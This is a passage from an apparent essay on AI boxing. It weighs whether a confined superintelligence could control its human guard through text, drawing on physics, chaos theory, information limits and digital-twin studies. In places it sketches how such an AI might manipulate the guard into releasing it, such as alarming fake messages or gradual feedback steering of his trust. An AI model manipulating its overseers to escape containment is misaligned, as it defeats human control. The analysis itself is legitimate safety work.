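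### Hacking as reductionism

In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, Gwern describes the hacker's way of thinking as extreme reductionism, and finds it in burglary, video games, stage magic and fraud. Ordinary users see a system as a few familiar things, such as files and passwords. A hacker ignores these, learns how the many smaller parts beneath them behave, and uses those parts to make the system do something else. A hotel burglar who can't get past a guarded door breaks into the next room and cuts through the wall with a drywall knife. An intruder notices that an office's guards in effect follow the rule "if laminated plastic, allow in", and pins on a piece of laminated plastic to get past them.

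Gwern concludes that such backdoors must exist unless someone has carefully engineered them away, because the properties people rely on, such as permission, do not exist at the lower levels. A computer's permissions, for example, are ultimately made of bits and circuits that have nothing to do with permission.

This is only half right. If permission does not exist at the level of the circuits, the circuits alone do not guarantee it. But there may still be no practical way around it. Heat flows by itself from hot things to cold ones, and that rule does not exist at the level of single molecules either, since any one collision could just as well happen in reverse. Yet inventors have never found a way to move heat from cold things to hot ones without using energy. An air conditioner moves heat from a cool room to a hot street, but it needs electricity to do so. Getting around the rule would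 require tracking and sorting an enormous number of molecules, which would use at least as much energy as it saved.

Gwern's examples also show that a trick can look like magic without relying on any unknown law. Gwern quotes the magician Teller, who says that people fall for a trick when it takes more time, money and practice than they would think worth spending. Teller and his partner Penn once produced 500 live cockroaches from a top hat on a talk-show host's desk. They spent weeks preparing, hired an entomologist to supply slow-moving cockroaches, and built the secret compartment out of foam-core, one of the few materials cockroaches can't cling to.

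A superintelligence could put similarly unreasonable effort into a conversation. It might weigh each word against everything the guard had ever written to it, or spend months preparing a remark that the guard would take for an aside. This is a good reason to worry, perhaps a better one than unknown laws. But it would not count as strong uncontainability, because the guard would understand the trick once somebody explained it.

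### Why a brain is harder to probe than a computer

Hackers find many of their tricks by trial and error. Gwern notes that mindless search methods, from cats to evolutionary algorithms, are hopeless at first but can eventually find inputs that no expert would have thought of, because they don't rule out what ought to be impossible. These methods need a great many attempts. Attackers can make them on a phone or laptop by buying the same model, copying the software, and crashing and restoring it thousands of times. The camera attack depended on a phone that repeated the same secret operation for an hour, and Rowhammer attackers benefit because a memory cell that has flipped once will often flip again.

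Nobody can buy a second copy of a guard or restore him to his state before a failed attempt. People also differ from each other far more than two phones of the same model do. If a trick depended on the fine wiring of one brain, an attacker who succeeded with one person would learn little about how to repeat it with the next. This is a serious problem for any exploit that acts directly on neurons, because the fine details would probably matter most there.

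It is less of a problem for an AI that looks for psychological regularities. People are similar enough that an AI that had talked with millions of them could learn which approaches tend to work, even if it could never try two openings on the same unsuspecting person. An AI that a company had confined after years of public use might have plenty of this experience, but one that had only ever talked with a single guard would have none. The AI might also practise on a model of the guard, but it would have to build that model largely from what he typed.

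A flaw in human brains would be harder to fix than a flaw in computers. When researchers find a flaw in a phone, the manufacturer can send an update to every phone of that model. If someone found a flaw that all human brains shared, people could warn each other about it, but nobody could remove it.

### What ignorance is evidence of

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk that criticises fears about AI, opens with a story from 1945. As physicists prepared to test the first atomic bomb, someone asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough, and the worry was that the reaction would spread through the air by itself. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. They could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood.

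Nobody could do a calculation like that for a guard talking to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky is right about this, and nobody knows enough about brains to be certain that no message could ever take control of a person.

But a lack of knowledge about the brain is not itself evidence that the brain contains exploits. Medieval people knew too little physics to see that an air conditioner would work, and for the same reason Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel in the thirteenth century that he wrongly thought would turn forever. Unknown laws of the brain might likewise limit control. For example, people might become sharply harder to steer the further a request lies from anything they already want.

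What a superintelligence could do to a brain also depends on the means it has. Alchemists hoped to turn lead into gold in a furnace, and no amount of knowledge would have made that possible. Physicists have since done it with a particle accelerator, in amounts far too small to see. Similarly, a superintelligence that could operate directly on a brain might do things that no superintelligence could do by sending text.

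To get from "nobody knows" to "probably", Yudkowsky would need to show that similar systems have usually turned out to have such flaws. Large computer programs usually do contain serious flaws, but there are fewer examples among living things. Some fungi take over the behaviour of ants, but they grow inside the ant's body and evolved this ability over millions of years.

For a confined AI to control its guard through unknown laws, at least three things would have to be true. Some way of controlling him would have to exist, text would have to be enough to trigger it, and the AI would have to find it without practising on him. If someone gave each of these an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. These figures are made up, and a sceptic could choose much smaller ones. But a one-in-eight risk would be intolerable to anyone responsible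 for confining the AI, even though the AI probably couldn't control the guard this way.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about who has the burden of proof. A security engineer treats a system as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, and Oldhand judges the brain the same way. Nobody has ever had a secure mind, if that means one that never accepts an invalid argument or picks up a bad idea from someone else. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to let a person talk to a superintelligence. But the claim that the superintelligence could make that person do nearly anything is empirical and needs evidence. Showing that people accept bad arguments is not enough, because a person can believe many foolish things and still refuse to pick up an axe.

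## The physics objection: words act only through known mechanisms

Someone who hears Yudkowsky's argument about unknown laws may reply that there is nothing mysterious about how a message gets into a brain. A screen gives off light, the light enters the eyes, and nerve cells do the rest. An AI that took over a person by text would need something like telepathy, and telepathy does not exist. Set out in steps, the objection is:

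1. A conversation can reach a brain only as light or sound (or as touch, for someone reading Braille).
2. Physicists know the basic laws that govern light, sound and nerve cells.
3. So no unknown force or particle plays any part in what words do to people.
4. So words can do only familiar things, such as informing, persuading, deceiving and frightening, and nothing they do deserves the name of mind control.

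The claim about light and sound is hard to dispute. If physicists also know the relevant laws, as Sean Carroll has argued in detail, then we can rule out unknown forces. The objection's weak point is its final step, which depends on an unstated premise.

### Carroll's case that the basic laws are known

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life. He calls these laws the Core Theory, a term from the physicist Frank Wilczek. It combines the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every known force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is not extreme. It applies to everything on Earth but not to black holes. Leaving nuclear reactions aside, everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable atomic nuclei that interact through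 electromagnetism and gravity, and if Carroll is right, a brain involves no other matter or forces.

In a talk he summarised as *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* (2015), Carroll argues that everyday life depends neither directly on a deeper level of reality, such as the strings of string theory, nor on undiscovered particles and forces. These are the two ways he sketched in which everyday life could fall outside the Core Theory.

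His argument about the deeper level relies on effective field theory, a method for describing what happens below a chosen energy, called the cutoff, without knowing what happens above it. An effective field theory has a built-in limit that depends on the energy of each colliding particle. An older theory such as Newton's law of gravity might have failed where gravity was strong, where it was weak, or where things moved fast, and physicists could find out only by looking. With an effective field theory, physicists who have tested it up to some energy can have some confidence in it at all lower energies, even in places where nobody has tested it, such as inside a thinking brain.

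This confidence assumes that quantum mechanics and relativity hold, and that experiments far apart do not affect each other. Steven Weinberg argued in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* that any quantum theory meeting such conditions will very likely look like a field theory at low enough energies, whatever it looks like at higher ones. He called this a "folk theorem" because nobody had proved it rigorously.

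The energies in a brain are tiny compared with those that physicists have tested. An electron volt (eV) is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt.

| Process | Energy per particle, in eV |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Visible light from a screen | about 2 to 3 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
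| Carroll's generous ceiling for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Energy up to which colliders have tested the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |

The equations of an effective theory include an infinite series of corrections for physics above the cutoff. These corrections are proportional to powers of E/Λ, where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the cutoff. For light of 2 eV and a cutoff of 10¹¹ eV, the ratio is 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A correction could matter in a brain only if the number multiplying it were enormous, and experiments limit how large that number can be. Wilczek similarly argues in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that physicists have tested these equations far more accurately, and under far harsher conditions, than chemistry or biology requires.

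### Why a new force on neurons would have shown up

An undiscovered particle, X, could take part in the chemistry of thought only if it pushed on electrons or nuclei. In quantum field theory, a rule called crossing symmetry implies that if X can push on an electron, an electron and its antiparticle can also annihilate to produce an X and an anti-X. Collisions of ordinary matter can therefore produce any particle that affects ordinary matter, and physicists can look for it there.

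Physicists have looked for unknown light particles. In the 1990s a collider near Geneva produced large numbers of Z bosons, heavy particles that quickly decay into lighter ones. Each extra kind of light particle would give the Z another way to decay and so shorten its life. The measurements matched 2.984 kinds of neutrino, give or take 0.008, and three kinds are known. Carroll concludes that there are no unknown particles lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV that interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do.

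That limit is very strict, because neutrinos hardly interact with anything. About 10 trillion of them pass through each square centimetre near the Earth every second, and by Carroll's estimate only about one will interact with an atom in a person's body in that person's lifetime. A particle that interacted with atoms even less often could not play a part in anyone's thinking.

Colliders might have missed much heavier particles, but if these were common, their total mass would exceed astronomers' limit on dark matter. There could be at most about three particles of 10¹¹ eV per litre, so a human brain would hold at most about four at any moment.

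A new force could also come from particles that interact too weakly to detect one by one, as gravity presumably does. Carroll considers a force between neurons and even one between different brains. Experimenters have searched for such forces by measuring how objects of different composition attract or repel each other. At ranges of a millimetre or more, any new force must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. The gravitational attraction between two brains a metre apart equals the weight of roughly a hundred-millionth of a gram, so any new force between them would be less than a thousandth of that.

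The limits are looser at short range. At a thousandth of a millimetre, which is smaller than most cells, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity. It would still be about 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism, and the electrical forces between neighbouring molecules would be much stronger than it.

If Carroll is right, telepathy, astrology and life after death are impossible. An AI could then affect a guard's mind only through the guard's senses, or by acting on the guard's body in some other ordinary way. Carroll does not claim to have proved this, and he says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we understand the higher levels, such as psychology and economics.

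### Have physicists thought this before?

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computational complexity blog, asks whether leading minds at many times in history would also have said they understood the physics of everyday life. The ancient Greeks probably thought so, and so did physicists after Newton. Everyday life now includes satellite navigation, which would go wrong if engineers ignored relativity. One commenter recalled that in 1874 a Munich professor advised the young Max Planck, who later started the quantum revolution, against going into physics on the grounds that almost everything in it had been discovered.

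Carroll had already answered this kind of objection in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, a reply to his critics. He points out that a century earlier, anyone could have named everyday facts that the known laws could not explain, such as why the Sun shines and why tables are solid, and he asks for one such fact today. The comparison with Planck's professor is therefore weaker than it looks, though it is a fair warning against overconfidence. The blogger is right that new technology can also widen what counts as everyday life, but reading a screen still involves the same energies as before.

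In a forum debate about whether engineers could prove AI systems safe, one sceptic offered to bet against Carroll at high odds. The sceptic expected at least one common experience to depend on physics that nobody yet understands, such as how gravity and quantum theory fit together. Nobody can calculate from the Core Theory what a pan of water will do, the sceptic argued, so nobody would notice if the water's behaviour departed from the theory. A physicist who knew the theory but had never seen ice could not predict the exotic forms that water takes under high pressure. The sceptic would have conceded the bet if physicists broadly agreed that it was lost.

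Another participant replied that physicists do know what they leave out. They ignore the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water because it is too weak to matter. This participant thought the Core Theory would give the right freezing point if an impossibly powerful computer could apply it without approximations. A third pointed out that Carroll would agree with much of what the sceptic said, since describing water can require new approximations without requiring new laws.

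The sceptic's example is weak. *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022) describes how physicists already combine gravity and quantum theory at ordinary energies, where the quantum corrections are small. They lack a theory for extreme conditions. Newton's gravity also does not support the sceptic's claim that scientists often notice the faults in an old theory only once they have a better one. Astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory more than fifty years before Einstein explained why.

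The sceptic is right that nobody has checked the Core Theory against a whole brain. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that we have "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the theory fully describes conscious beings, because physicists do very few fundamental experiments inside them. Page thinks a departure from the theory is improbable, but he speculates that whatever links brains to experience might let signals cross part of a brain faster than light. This would save between 10 attoseconds and 300 picoseconds. A single nerve pulse lasts more than three million times as long as even the upper figure, so a guard would not notice the difference.

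Some physicists think a departure is more likely. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, an essay from April 2026, gives "significant, if not overwhelmingly high, credence" to new laws tied to consciousness. One argument for such laws, from the psychologist William James, is that pain and pleasure seem well suited to keeping animals alive, which would be a strange coincidence if experience had no effect on what animals do. *Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (2019) explores what such laws might look like, using simple models in which a complex structure follows rules that do not come from the rules for its parts.

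Carroll lists this possibility among the loopholes in his argument. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles would not. He knows of no careful study of this and sees little reason for one. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) relies on philosophical arguments about consciousness and reports no measurement that conflicts with the Core Theory. A physicalist can also reply to James that pain has effects because it is a brain process.

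Emily Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions whether what happens at large scales always depends entirely on what happens at smaller ones, as physicists usually assume. Physicists have equations for how the strength of a force changes from smaller scales to larger ones, and Adlam argues that these equations can nearly always run in reverse. If the large-scale rules fix the small-scale ones just as well as the other way round, the equations give no reason to call the small scale more fundamental. There might even be nothing physically real at the smallest scales.

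This gives little support to the idea that strange influences could act on the brain. Adlam is mainly concerned with distances far smaller than an atom, and says that the failure of this kind of reduction would not show that mental events are irreducible to physical ones. Carroll's claim would also hold if nothing more fundamental underlies the Core Theory, since he argues only that everyday life depends on it.

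The case for known basic laws is strong, but somewhat less direct for brains than for rocks. It relies on brains following the same rules as other matter, and nobody has found any sign that they don't.

### From a sentence on a screen to a finger on a key

Suppose the AI sends its guard the message "Your daughter's school just called." The guard's eyes jump along the line, pausing for about a quarter of a second at a time, while each lens focuses light from the screen onto the retina. The light straightens a bent molecule inside a light-sensitive cell. This starts a chain of chemical reactions that closes channels in the cell's outer membrane, and the cell releases less of the chemical it uses to signal to its neighbours. Other cells in the retina compare the light falling on adjacent patches, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results out of each eye.

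The fibres carry brief electrical pulses. In each pulse, sodium ions rush into the fibre and potassium ions flow out, which changes the voltage across its membrane by about a tenth of a volt for about a thousandth of a second. The signals pass through a relay near the middle of the brain to the visual cortex, where many cells respond to edges and strokes. Further along, usually on the left side, a region responds to strings of letters, and other regions process the words and grammar.

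The message's effect depends on the guard. If he has a daughter and it is a school day, he may feel alarm before he has finished thinking about the message. If he decides to answer, cells in his motor cortex send pulses down his spinal cord. Nerves in his arm then release the chemical acetylcholine onto the muscles, which contract, and a finger presses a key.

Neuroscientists understand the two ends of this path much better than the middle. But the physics objection is right that every stage they have examined involves ordinary atoms and electrical forces, and that they haven't needed telepathy or a new force to explain what they see.

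Physics is much less useful for predicting which sentence will lead to which act. A guard with no children gets the same light from the same message but is only puzzled by it, and a guard who reads only Thai sees a row of marks. Changing "school" to "dentist" hardly alters the light, but the guard may then stay in his chair. Predicting what he will do requires knowing about his family, his language and his suspicions, which the Core Theory does not include.

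The faintness of the light also doesn't limit how much a message can make someone do. The energy for the guard's response comes from his food, and almost none of it comes from the light. A few words about a fire can send a thousand people running out of a theatre.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sean Carroll*, Carroll says that understanding particles and forces would certainly not let us understand the mind, or even ice cream. He calls it absurd to expect the basic laws to give "any direct insight on how the brain works."

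### The missing premise

The absence of unknown forces rules out mind control only if we also assume, roughly, that knowing the basic laws tells us what they can do on a large scale, and that what they can do is modest. This premise is easy to test once it is stated openly.

Someone can know the basic laws of physics without knowing all their effects. Carroll compares this to knowing the rules of chess without being a grandmaster. A beginner playing a grandmaster knows every legal move and still loses without understanding why. Physicists have often known the laws but failed to foresee their effects. In 1986, about sixty years after they had worked out quantum mechanics, two researchers found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than most experts thought possible. This required no new particles or forces, but nobody had predicted it from the laws.

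The effects can also be large. In 1943 the Swiss chemist Albert Hofmann swallowed a quarter of a milligram of LSD, which he thought was a cautious dose. Soon he could barely speak and feared he was going mad. LSD is made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, and it acts on the brain through ordinary chemistry. Anyone who had argued beforehand that known physics ruled out such an effect would have been wrong.

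Unlike a sentence, LSD has to enter the bloodstream, so the example does not show that text could have such an effect. It shows only that the premise is false as a general rule. Someone who doubts that text could control a person needs a more specific reason to think its effects are limited.

Basic laws sometimes set firm limits, as conservation of energy does by ruling out perpetual motion machines. For the objection to work this way, someone would have to find a similar law for people, perhaps a quantity that words can never change by much. Physicists have no such law. There may be good psychological reasons to think that people resist certain requests, but the evidence for those would come from observing people rather than from physics.

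The physics of the channel gives a guard some protection. If his own software draws the letters, in a font and at a brightness he has chosen, the AI controls only which characters appear and, at most, when they appear. It cannot flash the screen or fill it with strange patterns, so nearly all its effects on his brain must come through his reading. The AI would have very few ways to deliver an exploit that worked on neurons regardless of what the message meant, so the guard should worry mainly about what he reads and how he reacts to it.

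Carroll and Yudkowsky could both be right, since Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on new physics.

The phrase "deserves the name" is also a problem. Control can work through a mechanism that is thoroughly understood, as when a child steers a toy car by radio. Some people reserve "mind control" for something occult, which known physics rules out by definition, but a guard who found himself doing whatever the AI wanted would not be much reassured to learn that it had used only words on a screen.

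### If minds are physical, can they be controlled?

Physicalism can also support a reply to the physics objection. In the conversation that MIRI published, Sam Harris says that "obviously, a physical system can manipulate another physical system", and points out that people do this to each other all the time. He was answering people who doubt that a machine would ever deceive anyone, which he calls a kind of magical thinking. By the same reasoning, if a guard's mind is nothing more than his brain, and his brain is a physical mechanism, then a superintelligence could presumably manipulate that mechanism.

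Yudkowsky comes close to saying this in the same conversation. He says people cannot treat a brain as a mechanical system and steer it where they want, and he attributes this to the limits of human intelligence.

Physicalism removes one reason for thinking people are safe from control, since it implies that physical causes can in principle affect every part of a person. When neurosurgeons pass a weak current into the right spot on an awake patient's motor cortex, the patient's hand moves, and patients have insisted that the surgeon moved it. So one person can control at least simple movements of another's body by known means.

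But the surgeon uses an electrode, and the AI has only text. Starting from the guard's current state, a series of messages could bring about only some of the states his brain could physically be in. The AI can make him do a particular act only if one of those reachable states leads to it. Physicalism does not tell us what share of the physically possible states messages can reach.

A pocket calculator shows how large the gap can be. It is entirely physical, and an engineer may know every transistor in it. If its circuits have no faults, no series of key presses will make it answer 2 + 2 with 5. The engineer could get that result with a soldering iron, but someone who had only the keys could not, however intelligent they were. Human brains are far more open to influence than calculators and surely have many faults, so R must be large. It contains every state that reading has ever put anyone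 like the guard into. The two sides disagree about whether it also contains states in which he would do nearly anything, and physicalism does not settle that question.

Harris's point is therefore good evidence for influence, which hardly anyone denies, but not for control. It is also a fair answer to people who think a machine could not manipulate a human because only humans have minds.

### Would a non-physical mind be safer?

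A person might hope that physicalism is false if it makes people sound like machines that someone could operate. Carroll admits that his argument assumes a physical world and that without this assumption "all bets are off". He asks anyone who believes in a non-physical mind to say how his equation should change to let that mind move the electrons in a brain.

Critics of non-physical minds often add that such a mind would violate conservation of energy. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), the philosopher of physics J. Brian Pitts calls this traditional objection question-begging. Energy is conserved in a system when nothing outside it interferes, and whether something outside interferes with brains is the point in dispute. Pitts thinks Carroll's question is better, because answering it requires specifying a change to the physics.

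Having a non-physical mind would not by itself protect a person from being controlled through conversation. If the mind only has experiences and never affects the brain, then the brain still produces every act, and an AI that could steer the brain could steer the person. If the mind does affect the brain, it still has to learn about the world through the senses, so it would still read the message about the school and worry about the daughter.

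A soul might be able to refuse a request regardless of the brain's state, which would be real protection. But drink, exhaustion and brain injuries all change what people decide to do, so any such power often fails. It would also have to withstand reasons that only look honest, because a soul that freely chose to believe a lie would still act on it.

If minds are not physical, they could be more vulnerable to control. The strongest argument against telepathy is that known physics rules it out, and someone who rejects physicalism can no longer rely on that argument. Many people who believed in souls also believed that spirits could tempt or possess them without speaking. Under physicalism, the guard at least knows that the AI can influence him only through what he sees, and that he can look away.

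## How far a brain can be predicted and steered through text

An AI that can reach its guard only through text has to work out what to write. The most thorough method would be to simulate his brain, try millions of messages on the simulation, and send him one that worked. This method faces two serious physical limits. Small errors in the simulation might grow until it no longer behaved like the guard, and two hours of text carries very little information compared with what a brain holds. But an AI might be able to steer the guard without such a simulation.

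### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two systems that start out almost identical soon behave quite differently. A simple example is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drop the digit before the decimal point, and repeat. The table shows the results for two starting numbers that agree to six decimal places.

| Steps | First number | Second number | Difference |
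|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31415927 | 0.31415981 | 0.00000054 |
| 2 | 0.415927 | 0.415981 | 0.000054 |
| 4 | 0.5927 | 0.5981 | 0.0054 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The rule contains no randomness, but after six steps the first number no longer helps predict the second. Because the difference grows tenfold with each step, measuring the starting number ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only one step. Weather is also chaotic, and beyond about ten days a detailed simulation of the atmosphere predicts it less accurately than historical averages do.

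AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that chaos makes some things about a person's brain unpredictable for any intelligence, however great. Its evidence is that single neurons, small networks of neurons and networks in the sense organs can all behave chaotically in some conditions but not others. Electrical recordings of whole brains are also unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether chaos or noise is responsible. AI Impacts also suspects that chaos is useful to brains, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it.

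The Lyapunov time is the time a small error in a chaotic system takes to grow about 2.7-fold. For neurons it is typically less than a second. If τ is the Lyapunov time, ε the starting error and Δ the largest error the predictor can tolerate, the prediction fails after roughly τ × ln(Δ/ε). With a Lyapunov time of one second and a starting error one ten-billionth of the largest tolerable error, an AI could predict for about 23 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would add only about seven seconds. AI Impacts is therefore a little too strict in concluding that, wherever the brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within a second. An AI that saw only typed words would start with a vastly larger error, so its predictions would fail sooner.

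This rules out a popular kind of story, in which the AI makes a remark that slightly changes the guard's tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in catastrophe. Some link in the chain would depend on something chaotic, so the AI could not have planned the outcome.

The argument is weaker for the guard's own decisions, because nobody has shown how much the chaos in neurons affects what people decide. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable. This may be because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic at the time, or because the chaos has steady averages. People can also predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, since their brains are alike. A guard who has arrived at nine every weekday for ten years will probably arrive at nine tomorrow, even if his neurons behave chaotically.

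### Steering by correction

A controller who can keep checking and correcting does not need a long forecast. Suppose someone wants to hold the number in the example at one third, which the rule leaves unchanged because ten times 0.333… is 3.333…, and dropping the 3 gives 0.333… again. They can measure the number and adjust it to within 0.001 of one third. By the next step the error has grown to at most 0.01, and they adjust again. They can keep the number near one third forever without predicting more than one step ahead. If they stop adjusting, they lose control within about three steps.

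People already deal with some chaotic systems this way. AI Impacts mentions cloud seeding, which gives partial control of the weather but would need daily adjustment. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot through more than a few bounces, but a player can react quickly and keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

Chaos can even help a controller, because a small push can have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA used the Moon's gravity to magnify small changes in an old spacecraft's course, and so sent it to a comet using little fuel. But the engineers knew the spacecraft's position very accurately, whereas an AI that reads a guard's messages has no comparable knowledge of his neurons.

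Corrections also have to arrive faster than the errors grow. An AI that gets a reply every half-minute cannot correct a process whose errors multiply every second, so it could not use conversation to hold a guard's neurons to a chosen pattern. This is a strong reason to doubt the top level of the five-level scale, where a noise makes the listener's arm move an inch to the left.

Feedback steering is much more plausible for things that change slowly, such as how far the guard trusts the AI or whether he resents his employer. These last for days or years, which gives the AI time to notice that a message went badly and try something else. The AI could also make the guard more likely to open the box without being able to predict when he would do it. If it raised his chance of opening the box from 1% a day to 5%, the chance that he would do so within thirty days would rise from 26% to 79%.

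The AI would lose some of this influence whenever the guard went home and talked to someone else. So it would need to make a change that lasted overnight, or get him to do something irreversible before he left.

### How much two hours of text can carry

At 240 words a minute, a guard who reads for two hours gets through 28,800 words. The amount of information in them depends on how hard each word is to guess from the ones before it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. According to *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits*, English carries about 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, or 5 to 7.5 bits for a five-letter word. At a generous 10 bits a word, the guard's two hours of reading contains about 290,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes.

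In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the biologists Zheng and Meister estimate how much information a brain could hold and how fast a person can use it. The table compares some of their figures with the guard's reading.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Two hours of thought at 10 bits a second | 72,000 |
| Two hours of reading | 290,000 |
| A year of reading for two hours a day | 10⁸ |
| The human genome, at most | 6 × 10⁹ |
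| A hundred years of taking in information without sleep | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| The strengths of all the connections in a brain, at most | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The last figure assumes 10¹⁴ connections with 5 bits each. It is 1.7 billion times the information in the guard's two hours of reading, and would take about 400,000 years to send at reading speed. Zheng and Meister call it a vast overestimate of what a brain needs to store, because genes and experience together could not supply nearly that much. But two hours of reading is still less than a hundred-thousandth of the most that genes and a lifetime of experience could supply.

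Zheng and Meister base their figure of 10 bits a second on many different tasks. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, which is about ten characters a second at one bit each. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying its arrangement takes 65 bits, so they take in about 12 bits a second. Estimates for reading are higher, at 28 to 45 bits a second, so 10 is a rough average and the guard's 40 is within the reading range. All these estimates count only differences that matter to the task, so hitting a key slightly harder adds no bits.

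An AI therefore could not give the guard a new personality by specifying each connection in the guard's brain. But a little information can still change a great many connections. Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex partly reorganised. They estimate that the kittens learned only about two bits, because only the range of angles they saw had changed. The kittens' own brains supplied the rest of the information needed for the rewiring.

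### Why a controller need not specify the whole brain

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains how people produce complicated behaviour from such a slow stream of choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube only has to decide which face to turn. Practised movements, reflexes and the cube's own mechanism handle the details of the turn. Conversation is similar because a few words can call up a lot of knowledge that the speaker and listener already share. An AI that made its guard want to open the box would not have to explain how to use his hands.

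A few words are enough only for things the guard can already do. Jiang argues that nobody could upload piano playing into a brain, because the skill depends on the player's own hands and on long practice. Similarly, an AI could use one sentence to call on a loyalty the guard already felt, but it might need months to create a new one.

In the 1950s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a controller needs to get a particular outcome despite disturbances. His law of requisite variety assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. In bits, the variety of outcomes is at least log₂ D − log₂ R.

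If a guard might raise any of twelve objections, each needing its own answer, an AI with only three answers would end up with at least four different outcomes. With twelve suitable answers, it could in principle reach the same outcome every time.

The controller has to match only the disturbances that would change the outcome it is meant to control. A thermostat can keep a room warm by switching a heater on and off, even though the room may contain 10²⁷ molecules of air, because nearly all arrangements of those molecules make no difference to the temperature. An AI trying to get the guard to open the box has one yes-or-no outcome to control. It needs enough responses to deal with his doubts, moods and questions, which are far fewer than the possible states of his brain.

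The AI has plenty of messages to choose from. It is more likely to run short of information about the guard, because it can answer an objection only if it knows what the objection is. If he types 20 words a minute for two hours, he gives it 2,400 words, or at most about 24,000 bits of information. If he answers every message with "No", he gives it almost none.

Ashby's law also sets only a minimum for how many different messages the AI needs. Even if the AI has enough, none of them may have the intended effect on the person.

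### Caplan's ten words

Bryan Caplan claims that no ten words could make him kill himself. He says the speaker's intelligence doesn't matter, because words don't work that way. His claim is about one person, one act and one length of message. He is also confident about AI in general, and gave Yudkowsky $100 in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 2030 (Caplan 2017).

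There are about 10⁴³ possible ten-word strings, but this does not show that any of them would work, just as having infinitely many odd numbers does not mean that one of them is divisible by two. Caplan cannot have checked all the strings either, so his confidence must come from what he knows about himself and about how words usually affect people, which is reasonable evidence but not proof.

Even if such a string existed, someone would still have to find it. At 240 words a minute, Caplan could read a ten-word string in 2.5 seconds. If he did nothing else for eighty years, he would read about a billion strings, or one in 10³⁴ of the total.

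The AI would therefore have to test its strings on a model of Caplan, and the model would have to be almost perfect. Suppose that a million strings would work and that the model flags all of them, but also flags one in every trillion of the others. It would then flag about 10³¹ useless strings, and only about one in 10²⁵ flagged strings would work. A cleverer search would skip most of the gibberish, but it would still tend to select strings that the model misjudged. Nobody has any record of Caplan doing the act in question, so there would be little data to train the model on the cases where accuracy mattered most.

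Chaos makes this harder. A string that depended on the exact state of Caplan's neurons might stop working within seconds, before the AI could find and send it. One that depended on something lasting, such as a deep fear, would work for longer, but Caplan or his friends might well already know about the weakness.

For these reasons, Caplan is very probably right in practice about ten words from a stranger, even if some string of words would work. A long conversation is different because the speaker can steer the person by choosing each message based on their earlier replies.

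### What a person's writing reveals

Unlike Caplan, the guard may not have published anything, but an AI might have his emails or old posts. Researchers have tested how well models can use such material by building "digital twins", AI models set up to answer as one particular person would.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as if they were each person. They compared the results with the people's real scores and with the models' answers without the posts. Reading the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did reading more of them. The models did worst with people whose traits were unusually strong or weak, often giving them scores near the middle. When GPT-4 received a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts,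 its answers were much more consistent with those scores. This suggests that its main difficulty was working out the personality from the writing.

Asking people direct questions does not always solve this. *Who are you?* (2026) reports on digital twins that researchers built from more than 500 survey answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the same people's other responses at only 0.20 on average. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites another analysis in which twins reached an accuracy of 0.765 with only demographic facts and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers.

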